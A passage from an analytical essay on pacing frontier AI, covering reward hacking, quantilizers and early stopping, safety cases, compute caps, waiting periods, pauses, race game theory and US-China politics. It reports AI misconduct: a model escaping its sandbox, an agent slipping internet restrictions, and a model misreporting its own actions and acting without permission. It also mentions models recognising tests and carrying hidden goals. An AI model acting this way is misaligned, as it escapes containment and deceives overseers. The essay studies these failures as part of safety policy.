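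Nobody has measured the chance that imperfect objectives will cause a catastrophe, or how quickly work on objectives would lower it. The experiments on reward hacking measure how often models cheat, which is different from how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. Automated researchers closed 85 percent of the gap on tests of deception, which shows that work on a known fault can go quickly, but not how much safer it makes a far more capable system. Work on objectives may not lower the risk at all if developers keep increasing optimisation pressure in the meantime.

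The table lists costs that supporters of each position acknowledge or that follow directly from what they propose.

| Position | Cost it accepts |
|---|---|
| A slower pace (Amodei) | Later cures, so some people die whom faster AI might have saved |
| A permanent ceiling (Maier and colleagues) | The loss of any benefit that only more capable systems could bring |
| Building, testing and correcting (Belrose) | Failures in use that harm real people |
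| Speed for human benefit (Andreessen) | A risk of disaster that more caution might have avoided |
| Growth of intelligence in any form (Verdon and bayeslord) | Humans may stop being the most important minds |
| The best date for people alive today (Bostrom's model) | Sometimes a high chance of extinction, with no weight for future generations |
| Faster AI for the sake of people alive today (Barnett) | Some risk that AIs replace humanity |

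## Proposed limits and the delay each would buy

Most of the limits that people have proposed or tried would delay AI by less than a year. Some apply during training and cause no delay, but they reduce how strongly a model can optimize an imperfect proxy. Others restrict what a whole company may do and when.

### Limits inside training

Developers most often limit training with a penalty on KL divergence from the base model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this penalty can fail when the reward's error is heavy-tailed, but it can still help when the reward is bounded. In the earlier example, the model gives two ordinary answers 49 percent of the time each (acceptability 0.9 and 0.6) and a hack 2 percent of the time (acceptability 0.4), and the hack gets the highest reward. Without any limit, training would make the model always give the hack.

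With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that does best is

$$\pi(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{M(x)/\beta}.$$

An answer's probability then depends on both its reward and how often the base model gave it. The hack starts out rare, so its slightly higher reward matters little until $\beta$ is very small.

Jessica Taylor proposed another limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the base model's answers by proxy score, keeps the top share $q$ of them by probability, and picks one of those at random. If $q$ is one half, the top half consists of the hack's 2 percentage points and 48 points of the better ordinary answer, so the average acceptability is

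$$\frac{0.02\times 0.4+0.48\times 0.9}{0.5}=0.88.$$

| Limit | How often the model gives the hack | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 4% | 0.82 |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.04$ | 6% | 0.86 |
| Penalty, $\beta=0.005$ | 69% | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

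Some optimisation is better than none here, as in Goldilocks' Law, and both methods fail when the developer sets them too loosely. To find the best setting, a developer would need to know the true acceptability of at least a sample of answers, including some hacks.

The quantilizer also limits harms the developer didn't foresee, an advantage the table doesn't show. It never makes any answer more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base model, so it can't multiply the expected harm by more than $1/q$, whatever the harm is. If the base model does something disastrous once in a million answers, a quantilizer that uses the top 1 percent does so at most once in 10,000. This limit is valuable when the proxy leaves something out. A penalty on KL divergence gives no such guarantee. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a model could make extreme answers 10,000 times as likely with only 0.08 units of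 divergence.

However, the guarantee is useful only if the base model is already safe in the given situation, and it weakens over long tasks. If an agent picks from the top 1 percent at each of three steps, a harmful sequence of three actions can become a million times as likely. A developer can apply the limit to whole attempts instead, but the agent then does about as well as the base model's best attempt out of a hundred. Much better results require a tiny $q$. If $q$ is one in a million, the bound on the disaster above rises to 100 percent, so it no longer limits the risk.

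Early stopping limits how long training runs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) derives when to stop so that the true reward never falls. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every way of behaving is a point in a space and every reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches the boundary of what is possible, then moves it along that boundary.

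Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that could separate the proxy from the true reward, and $\varphi$ the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is now moving. The true reward can't fall as long as

$$\varphi+\theta\le 90^\circ,$$

so training should stop when the sum exceeds 90 degrees. The worse the proxy might be, the earlier that happens.

Stopping training to avoid a possible loss can also give up true reward. Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees, and training moves 10 units straight along the proxy before a limit forces it to turn by 65 degrees. If the true reward rises by 1 per unit in its own direction, it has gained at least 8.7 by then. The rule stops training at the turn because the new direction could be as much as 95 degrees (65 + 30) from the true reward's, and the true reward falls when that angle exceeds 90. Another 10 units would have changed the true reward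 by between −0.9 and +8.2, depending on where its direction lies within 30 degrees of the proxy.

This result partly answers Maier and colleagues' claim that nobody can find a safe stopping point without a formula for the true goal, since the rule needs only an upper limit on the angle. But nobody has such a limit for a frontier model, because the model can face far too many situations to list. Developers who stop early today have to guess when to stop or watch independent ratings. Even stopping at the right time prevents only a later decline, and the proxy remains flawed.

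### Safety cases and capability thresholds

Developers choose $\beta$, $q$ or the stopping point themselves, and a developer in a hurry may choose badly. Rules for whole companies are meant to address this risk. One approach requires a company to make a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough, before it trains or uses a model above some level of capability.

Amodei's November essay proposes putting this into law, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks, including faults in alignment, each time they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The government could block a model whose risk was unacceptable. OpenAI has published its own plan for making safety cases before training.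 According to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), Sam Altman said in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs.

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a stricter form in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a monthly maximum. A company could stay under the maximum by using a less efficient but safer training method. If it caught a model trying to give its successor its own goals, it would have a reason to withdraw that model, whereas a general slowdown would let it keep using the model at a slower pace. Of the rules for companies, this one is the most closely connected to misspecification, because its restrictions depend on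 whether a particular system does what people want.

Developers may not have good enough evidence to show that a model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has a dangerous hidden goal. To lower that to 1 percent, it needs a result that safe models produce about 25 times as often as dangerous ones do. If every safe model and half of dangerous models would pass a test, a pass lowers the estimate only to 11 percent. Passing five such tests would be enough if the results were independent, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

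The maximum allowed risk might also have to be high. In an example from AI Futures Project, three companies each run an average risk of about 1 percent a month that AI irreversibly takes over, which adds up to about 42 percent over 18 months. The group calls such a threshold enormously high and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It also expects companies to press the assessors for lenient estimates.

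Others doubt that companies would supply honest material. The newsletter writer thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't know how a law could define them in a way that an unwilling company couldn't game. He also thinks companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Caps on computing power for research

A government could instead limit the computing power that companies spend on improving their models, since computing power is easier to measure than risk. AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to run existing models for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for work on capability. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, since either would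 let them use computing power counted as customer service for research.

Safety research and capability research overlap, as Belrose stressed, so an auditor would struggle to tell them apart. The group proposes making companies publish the results of the safety work and nearly all of its code. A company that used this share to make its models more capable would then bear the full expense of research that benefited its rivals. But researchers may avoid experiments on the company's best models, because publishing the code would reveal how those models work.

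A cap reduces the work on making models stronger but does not improve their objectives, whereas the safety share supports attempts to find better ones. A cap also adds most of its delay too early. Suppose the first stage of research would take 12 months and the second, when AI does most of the work, would take one. If a cap makes both stages take five times as long, it adds 48 months to the first and only four to the second. Yet the second stage is when mistakes are most dangerous and researchers have the best models to study.

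Some improvements also need so little computing power that they might never reach a cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among those that took significant resources to develop, the computing power required doubled every year. At that rate, research that now needs a tenth of what a cap allows would reach the cap after a little over three years.

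Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree, among other things, about whether to rely on safety cases or caps. Amodei favoured blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In August the group called well-run risk thresholds its best guess at the ideal system, but by December Lifland was arguing that safety cases are the wrong way to pace AI for now and that caps on research computing are more promising. The weaknesses the group had listed in August help explain the change. A safety case depends on an assessor's judgement, which a company can influence and a government can use to punish a company it dislikes. A cap applies to everyone equally, and a breach is easier to prove.

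As long as models can often tell when they are being tested, Lifland's order of priorities seems safer. But a cap restricts careful and careless projects alike, and it doesn't allow a company to scale further if it develops a better objective. If tests become reliable, the argument for safety cases will be stronger.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period would bar a company from using a new model to help build later ones for a set time. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In August, AI Futures Project had suggested that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this purpose.

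Of all the measures that would add time, a wait before a model helps build its successor adds it at the most useful point. A model with a hidden fault can do more damage once it writes training code, builds test environments or judges its successor's answers, because the fault may then enter the successor's objective. During the wait, people can look for such faults. If the company has released the model by then, users will look too, and they noticed the flattery in GPT-4o within days. Other faults take longer to find. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts, for example, missed an incident.

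Lifland reports how far the AI Futures Project's model expects these waits to push back two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls the figures for the longer wait highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger it.

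A simple calculation explains the rough size of these delays. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, researchers using the older model do work that would take seven days with the new one, so they lose seven days. They lose two weeks over two generations of models and four weeks over four. If each new model speeds up research by only 10 percent, they lose little more than a day per generation.

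A waiting period therefore causes the most delay when recursive self-improvement is fast, and a sceptic who expects it to be slow should expect little delay from the rule. The effect is smaller at present. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Losing all that help for 14 days would set the company back about a week, and the rule would set it back less because it could still use its older models.

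### What developers did in 2026

In August OpenAI slowed its own work after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring.

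In September OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Days later the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the paused models. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about which actions it had taken and at asking for permission before going ahead with tasks, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

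The two decisions in September dealt with different problems. OpenAI began the pause after an agent escaped containment. Better internet restrictions would make the same escape harder but would not change the agent's aims. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It hopes to keep the same base model and give it more reinforcement learning, which would be another chance to correct what the model learned from its rewards. This is the building-and-testing loop that optimists describe, except that the developer found the fault before release.

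Withholding a model from release does not by itself slow AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count release delays as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. A company may also use an unreleased model for its own research, where a tendency to exceed instructions could do as much harm as it would among customers. Release delays do protect users, and they allow more testing if anyone uses the time for it.

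Anthropic first changed its pace in the summer, when it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted pacing that outsiders could predict and verify, and serious preventative controls still seemed to him to be missing.

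Anthropic then moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said it would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its safety and security by then. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

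Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one started in November could have. The effect on safety could be larger than those few days suggest, since it depends on what the staff achieved. So far Anthropic has mostly reported better security, which makes it harder for a model with a wrong goal to do damage. It hasn't reported any change to the objectives the next model will train on.

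### A full pause

The simplest measure is to stop improving frontier models altogether. AI Futures Project points out that a government could enforce this by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, who would notice little difference. The group intended the halt as a stopgap until a less drastic rule was ready.

A pause stops optimisation pressure on new models from rising while it lasts, but some progress would still accumulate. Companies could stockpile training data before the pause began, and their engineers would still find ways to run models more cheaply. An international pause might also leave many chips idle. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use all of this at once, and capability might jump in the way Belrose feared.

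By December, Lifland wanted a pause as soon as possible. He would use it to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing its lead.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it. The question is useful because such a pause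 would remove the concern about rivals and leave only the other two reasons.

Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how much a single country can achieve. Amodei's September plan included coordination with China, but Lifland thinks the November essay implies that the United States could make the risk very small almost on its own. The long slowdown he thinks is necessary would outlast the American lead over China. The dispute is therefore largely about how long it takes to learn to align superintelligent AI. An American law might provide enough time if it takes a year or two, but only an international agreement could provide ten years.

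Such an agreement would need a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express compares it with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but each country would have to admit the other's inspectors or trust monitoring equipment that does not exist yet.

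### Which limits deal with the objective

Some of the proposed measures would reduce the harm from a misspecified objective even if nobody learned anything during the delay. A quantilizer would limit the harm from a bad proxy, and early stopping or a penalty for drift would do so less reliably. Without new knowledge, a full pause, a cap on research computing, a waiting period or a late start to pretraining would only delay the same model with the same faulty objective. A safety case requirement could block the model permanently, but only if existing tests revealed the fault.

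People would probably learn something during a delay, but some measures encourage this more than others. A cap that reserves a quarter of a company's computing power for published safety research supports learning directly. A waiting period gives people a chance to examine a model before it can affect its successor. A delay to pretraining or to a release leaves the company to decide how to use the time, so its value depends on that decision.

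The limits inside training have the opposite weakness. They make an imperfect objective less dangerous, but the developer alone decides how strict they are, and stricter limits make the model less capable. A law could connect the two kinds of limit. AI Futures Project's list of quantities that a pacing rule might target included computing power, measured capability and assessed risk, but not the optimisation pressure within a training run. An embedded evaluator could record how far reinforcement learning had moved a model from its base, and have independent judges check whether later versions were still improving. If the judges' ratings fell while the reward kept rising, the evaluator could ask the company to return to an earlier version.

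## Restraint by some developers and not others

An evaluator can ask one company to return to an earlier version of its model, but the company's rivals will carry on with theirs. If a careful developer slows down alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the systems that matter most may have worse objectives.

Suppose a careful developer working at full speed has a 10 percent chance of building a system whose objective leads to catastrophe, and a careless rival has a 30 percent chance. If each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters, the overall risk is 20 percent. Slowing down lowers the careful developer's risk to 5 percent, but if it then always finishes second, the overall risk rises to 30 percent. The slowdown reduces the overall risk only if the careful developer still has a more than 40 percent chance of finishing first. The objection is therefore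 strong against a long slowdown by one of several equal companies, but weak against a short one by a company with a comfortable lead.

This example takes the rival's speed as fixed. In practice, each developer's choice depends partly on what it expects the others to do.

### A game with two developers

Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or slow down, and again only the first system matters. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. Otherwise, the one that races finishes first. The first system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer raced and a 5 percent chance if its developer slowed down. If it is safe, its developer gets a payoff of 100 and the other gets 40. The table shows one developer's average payoff under two views of how bad a catastrophe would be.

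| Choices | Catastrophe counts as 0 | Catastrophe counts as −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 66.5 | 61.5 |
| It races, its rival slows down | 80 | 60 |
| It slows down, its rival races | 32 | 12 |
| Both race | 56 | 36 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether its rival races or slows down, so both race and get 56, although both would prefer the 66.5 from a joint slowdown.

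In the right-hand column, a developer should slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, because 61.5 is more than 60, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. The obstacle is now trust, since slowing down is the better choice only if the developer is at least 94 percent sure that its rival will do the same. If a catastrophe counts as −300, the developer needs to be only 43 percent sure, so good evidence of danger can make up for some missing trust.

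Verification helps in both cases. Where developers don't trust each other, inspections can build that trust. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer would still like to cheat, so inspections help only if the other can respond. If the rival notices the cheating in time and starts racing too, the cheater gets 56 instead of 80. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the rival's chance of noticing in time is above 56 percent. Inspections can therefore be imperfect and still deter cheating, if the rival responds quickly.

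A large lead changes the game more. Suppose one developer is sure to win if it races, but has a chance $x$ of losing its lead if it slows down while the other races. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the leader gets $95-63x$ by slowing down and 80 by racing, so it should slow down if $x$ is below 24 percent. The laggard should race if it has any chance of overtaking the leader, because it has nothing to lose by trying. It would have a reason to stop only if it valued a catastrophe below −280.

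*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities can exceed a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, which rises at a fixed rate. When the firms are tied, both pause if they are a little above the threshold and race if they are far above it. In the model, each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before, but a firm far above it would presumably have to pause for much longer. If real firms behave similarly, an agreement will be easier to reach before their capabilities get far above the threshold.

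Developers also face the temptation to race at every step. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice earns a player more in every round. If unsafe players ran no risk of losing everything, two who always made that choice would earn 68 each over the whole game, against 59 each for two who were always safe. Once that risk exceeds about 13 percent, both would do better by always being safe, but the unsafe choice would still earn each of them more in any single round. As the title indicates, falling behind pushes players towards unsafe choices. A leader that slows down may therefore ease the pressure on its rivals, but it may be tempted to make unsafe choices itself if they overtake it.

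### What builds up during a pause

In her 2023 essay, Belrose gave two further reasons to expect a pause to backfire. The first is overhang, the computing power and methods that build up while nobody is allowed to use them to train stronger models.

Suppose companies normally train with four times as much effective computing power each year, counting better methods as extra power. During a two-year pause, chips and methods keep improving, but only enough to double the available power each year. When the pause ends, a company can immediately train with four times the power of its last model. It would have reached that level a year earlier without the pause, so the pause has delayed AI by a year. But the whole increase arrives at once, which leaves people less time to notice and correct new faults. If chips and methods had kept improving at the full rate, the increase would have been sixteenfold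 and the pause would not have delayed AI at all.

A government could prevent the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If companies may increase their computing power at most fourfold a year after the pause, the full two-year delay remains and no increase is larger than usual. Belrose's critics said they wanted this kind of arrangement, with a pause as a stopgap until stronger regulation was ready. She answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't ensure that the regulation will follow. Her objection also applies to a gradual limit, which prevents the jump only while the agreement holds.

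Belrose's other reason is that she expected a pause to move research to places with looser rules, where developers might take less care. The United Arab Emirates already backs one possible destination, the Institute of Foundation Models. David Bellamy, a research scientist there, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. If the leaders alone paused for a year, the institute could overtake them.

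Data centres are harder to move than researchers, and a country that wants to replace the American companies needs very large numbers of advanced chips. This makes displacement slower than it would be for most software. Supporters of an international agreement cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but neither is a close match, because industry had substitutes for the chemicals and the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

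Belrose would oppose a global pause even if it worked, because she thinks enforcing one would be more dangerous than not having one. She put the chance that enforcement would lead to tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. Her critics replied that she was assuming a world government with military powers, and that an ordinary treaty with inspections might be enough.

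### Washington, Beijing and the American lead

President Donald Trump has refused to slow American AI development because he thinks China would benefit. Two days after Amodei published his September essay, Trump called the efforts to make his administration intervene a "SICK conspiracy", as KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. He also told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep that lead. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as giving the reason that "whoever wins AI, wins".

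That belief changes the game from a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma. If the loser of a safe race gets 0 instead of 40, and catastrophe is set at −100, a joint slowdown is worth 42.5 and racing alone is worth 60. Two governments that both accept Trump's description would therefore have a motive to cheat on an agreement even if each was certain that the other would keep it.

But rivalry counts much less against a joint slowdown than against slowing down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) writes a country's security as

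$$U_i=m_i-\psi m_j,$$

where $m_i$ is its own AI capability, $m_j$ is its rival's and $\psi$ measures the rivalry. Suppose $\psi$ is 1 and each country reaches a capability of 10 at full speed and 6 if it slows down. A country that slows down alone loses 4 units of security. If both slow down, neither loses any, because their relative position is unchanged.

China's government also rejected Amodei's essay, though it did not defend racing. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it included so many measures to contain China.

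Those measures are central to Amodei's plan. He wants Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic makes the same case in its scenarios for 2028, crediting export controls with preserving the democracies' lead in computing power. Amodei would use this lead to slow down without falling behind. As Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down*, he accepts that the lead also limits how far the democracies can slow down.

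The New Indian Express describes an unresolved tension in asking the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. It relies on a model of two competing countries, developed at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the sprint ends when the laggard fears a catastrophe more, and cutting its supply of chips is no substitute for that fear. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a similar model, in which racing speeds up development but reduces safety, and the result depends on the size of the leader's advantage and the harm uncontrolled AI would cause.

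The simpler game above gives a similar answer, but it also shows that export controls can help by lowering $x$, the laggard's chance of overtaking. When $x$ is 20 percent, the leader can reduce the overall risk from 20 percent to 8 percent by slowing down instead of racing. The laggard still races, so the risk stays above the 5 percent that a joint slowdown would bring. Amodei's combination is therefore consistent as a way to gain some time. It is less suited to winning China's agreement, because a government that sees pacing as a means of containing it has less reason to trust the other side.

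The time gained is also short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. A lead of that size could cover the extra year he hopes for only if everything went well. Lifland, who thinks many years are needed, would also try to slow China down if talks on a joint slowdown failed.

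Susan Rice, the national security adviser under President Obama, has also called for a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models until both governments can ensure that people stay in control. WKAR quotes Amodei as saying that any agreement needs either "ironclad verifiability" or terms so limited that cheating "would not be militarily existential". His model for a speed limit is SALT, the talks where the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. A speed limit would be harder to verify, because satellites that could count missiles can't measure how fast AI improves itself.

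In November Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. A hotline can't confirm that either side has slowed down, but shared accident reports might change how much each side fears an accident. In the game, that fear does more than chip controls to make a laggard stop.

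### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Smaller developers object that a slowdown would preserve the leaders' advantage. Bellamy told NPR that the company with the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, said a privately coordinated slowdown would favour the few companies that already have the most computing power, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves or close.

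A rule's effect on competition depends on whom it covers. If every developer has to freeze, a company six months behind stays six months behind. A limit that binds only the companies with the strongest models lets the others catch up, at least until they reach the limit themselves. Amodei's proposed legislation would set a limit of this second kind. It could still favour large companies by imposing heavy paperwork. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, argues that a ten-person start-up can't comply with rules that Anthropic has the staff to follow. Legislators could address much of that complaint by exempting developers far from the frontier.

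Others ask why a company with a commercial interest should influence the pace. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He argues that evaluators paid a fifth of what the employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that the money to pay them equally would come from people with a stake in it. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal.

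Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also argues that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits, though, that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that a company in second place can set an example too.

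The financial cost of Anthropic's restraint is hard to judge. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the delay to its next model, so investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do it much harm. Freedom Bunker reports that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, so Anthropic's example had not stopped its rivals from releasing models.

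Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for collusion. They filed the suit on 18 September in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and thereby made subscriptions less valuable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Their main evidence is that the heads of the other three companies publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. The court must decide whether these statements amount to an agreement. The companies had not yet responded to the allegations at the time of the September reports.

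The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. In a longer version of the same report, Huamani (2026) quotes their complaint that the companies want to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accept that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation. In the game's terms, the plaintiffs would allow the unilateral slowdown that leaves a developer worst off and forbid the private agreement that both developers would prefer. Developers who want a joint slowdown would then need a law or an official exemption.

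Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to mediate discussions between companies, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman welcomed consistent federal requirements but said that OpenAI could begin work without waiting for an exemption or a law. Each company can admit evaluators and publish its tests without agreeing on anything with its rivals. But an agreed limit on pace is harder to distinguish from an agreement not to compete, which is a good reason for a public authority to set the limit.

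### Who should slow down, and how

The objection succeeds against a long slowdown by one developer whose rivals are close behind and less careful. It doesn't count against measures that barely slow development, such as isolating agents better during tests, or against a short delay by a company with a real lead. It is also a reason to prefer laws to voluntary promises, and agreements that each side can check to those that rest on trust.

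The argument about careless rivals gives no reason to think that imperfect objectives are safe. Someone who fears that a careless rival will build a system with a worse objective already accepts that bad objectives are dangerous. If the game had no chance of catastrophe at any speed, slowing down would achieve nothing, but there would also be no reason to fear a careless winner's objectives. The figures of 20 and 5 percent are assumptions of the game, so its results can't confirm them. Trump's argument is different because it concerns which country becomes more powerful, and it would apply even if developers could specify objectives perfectly.
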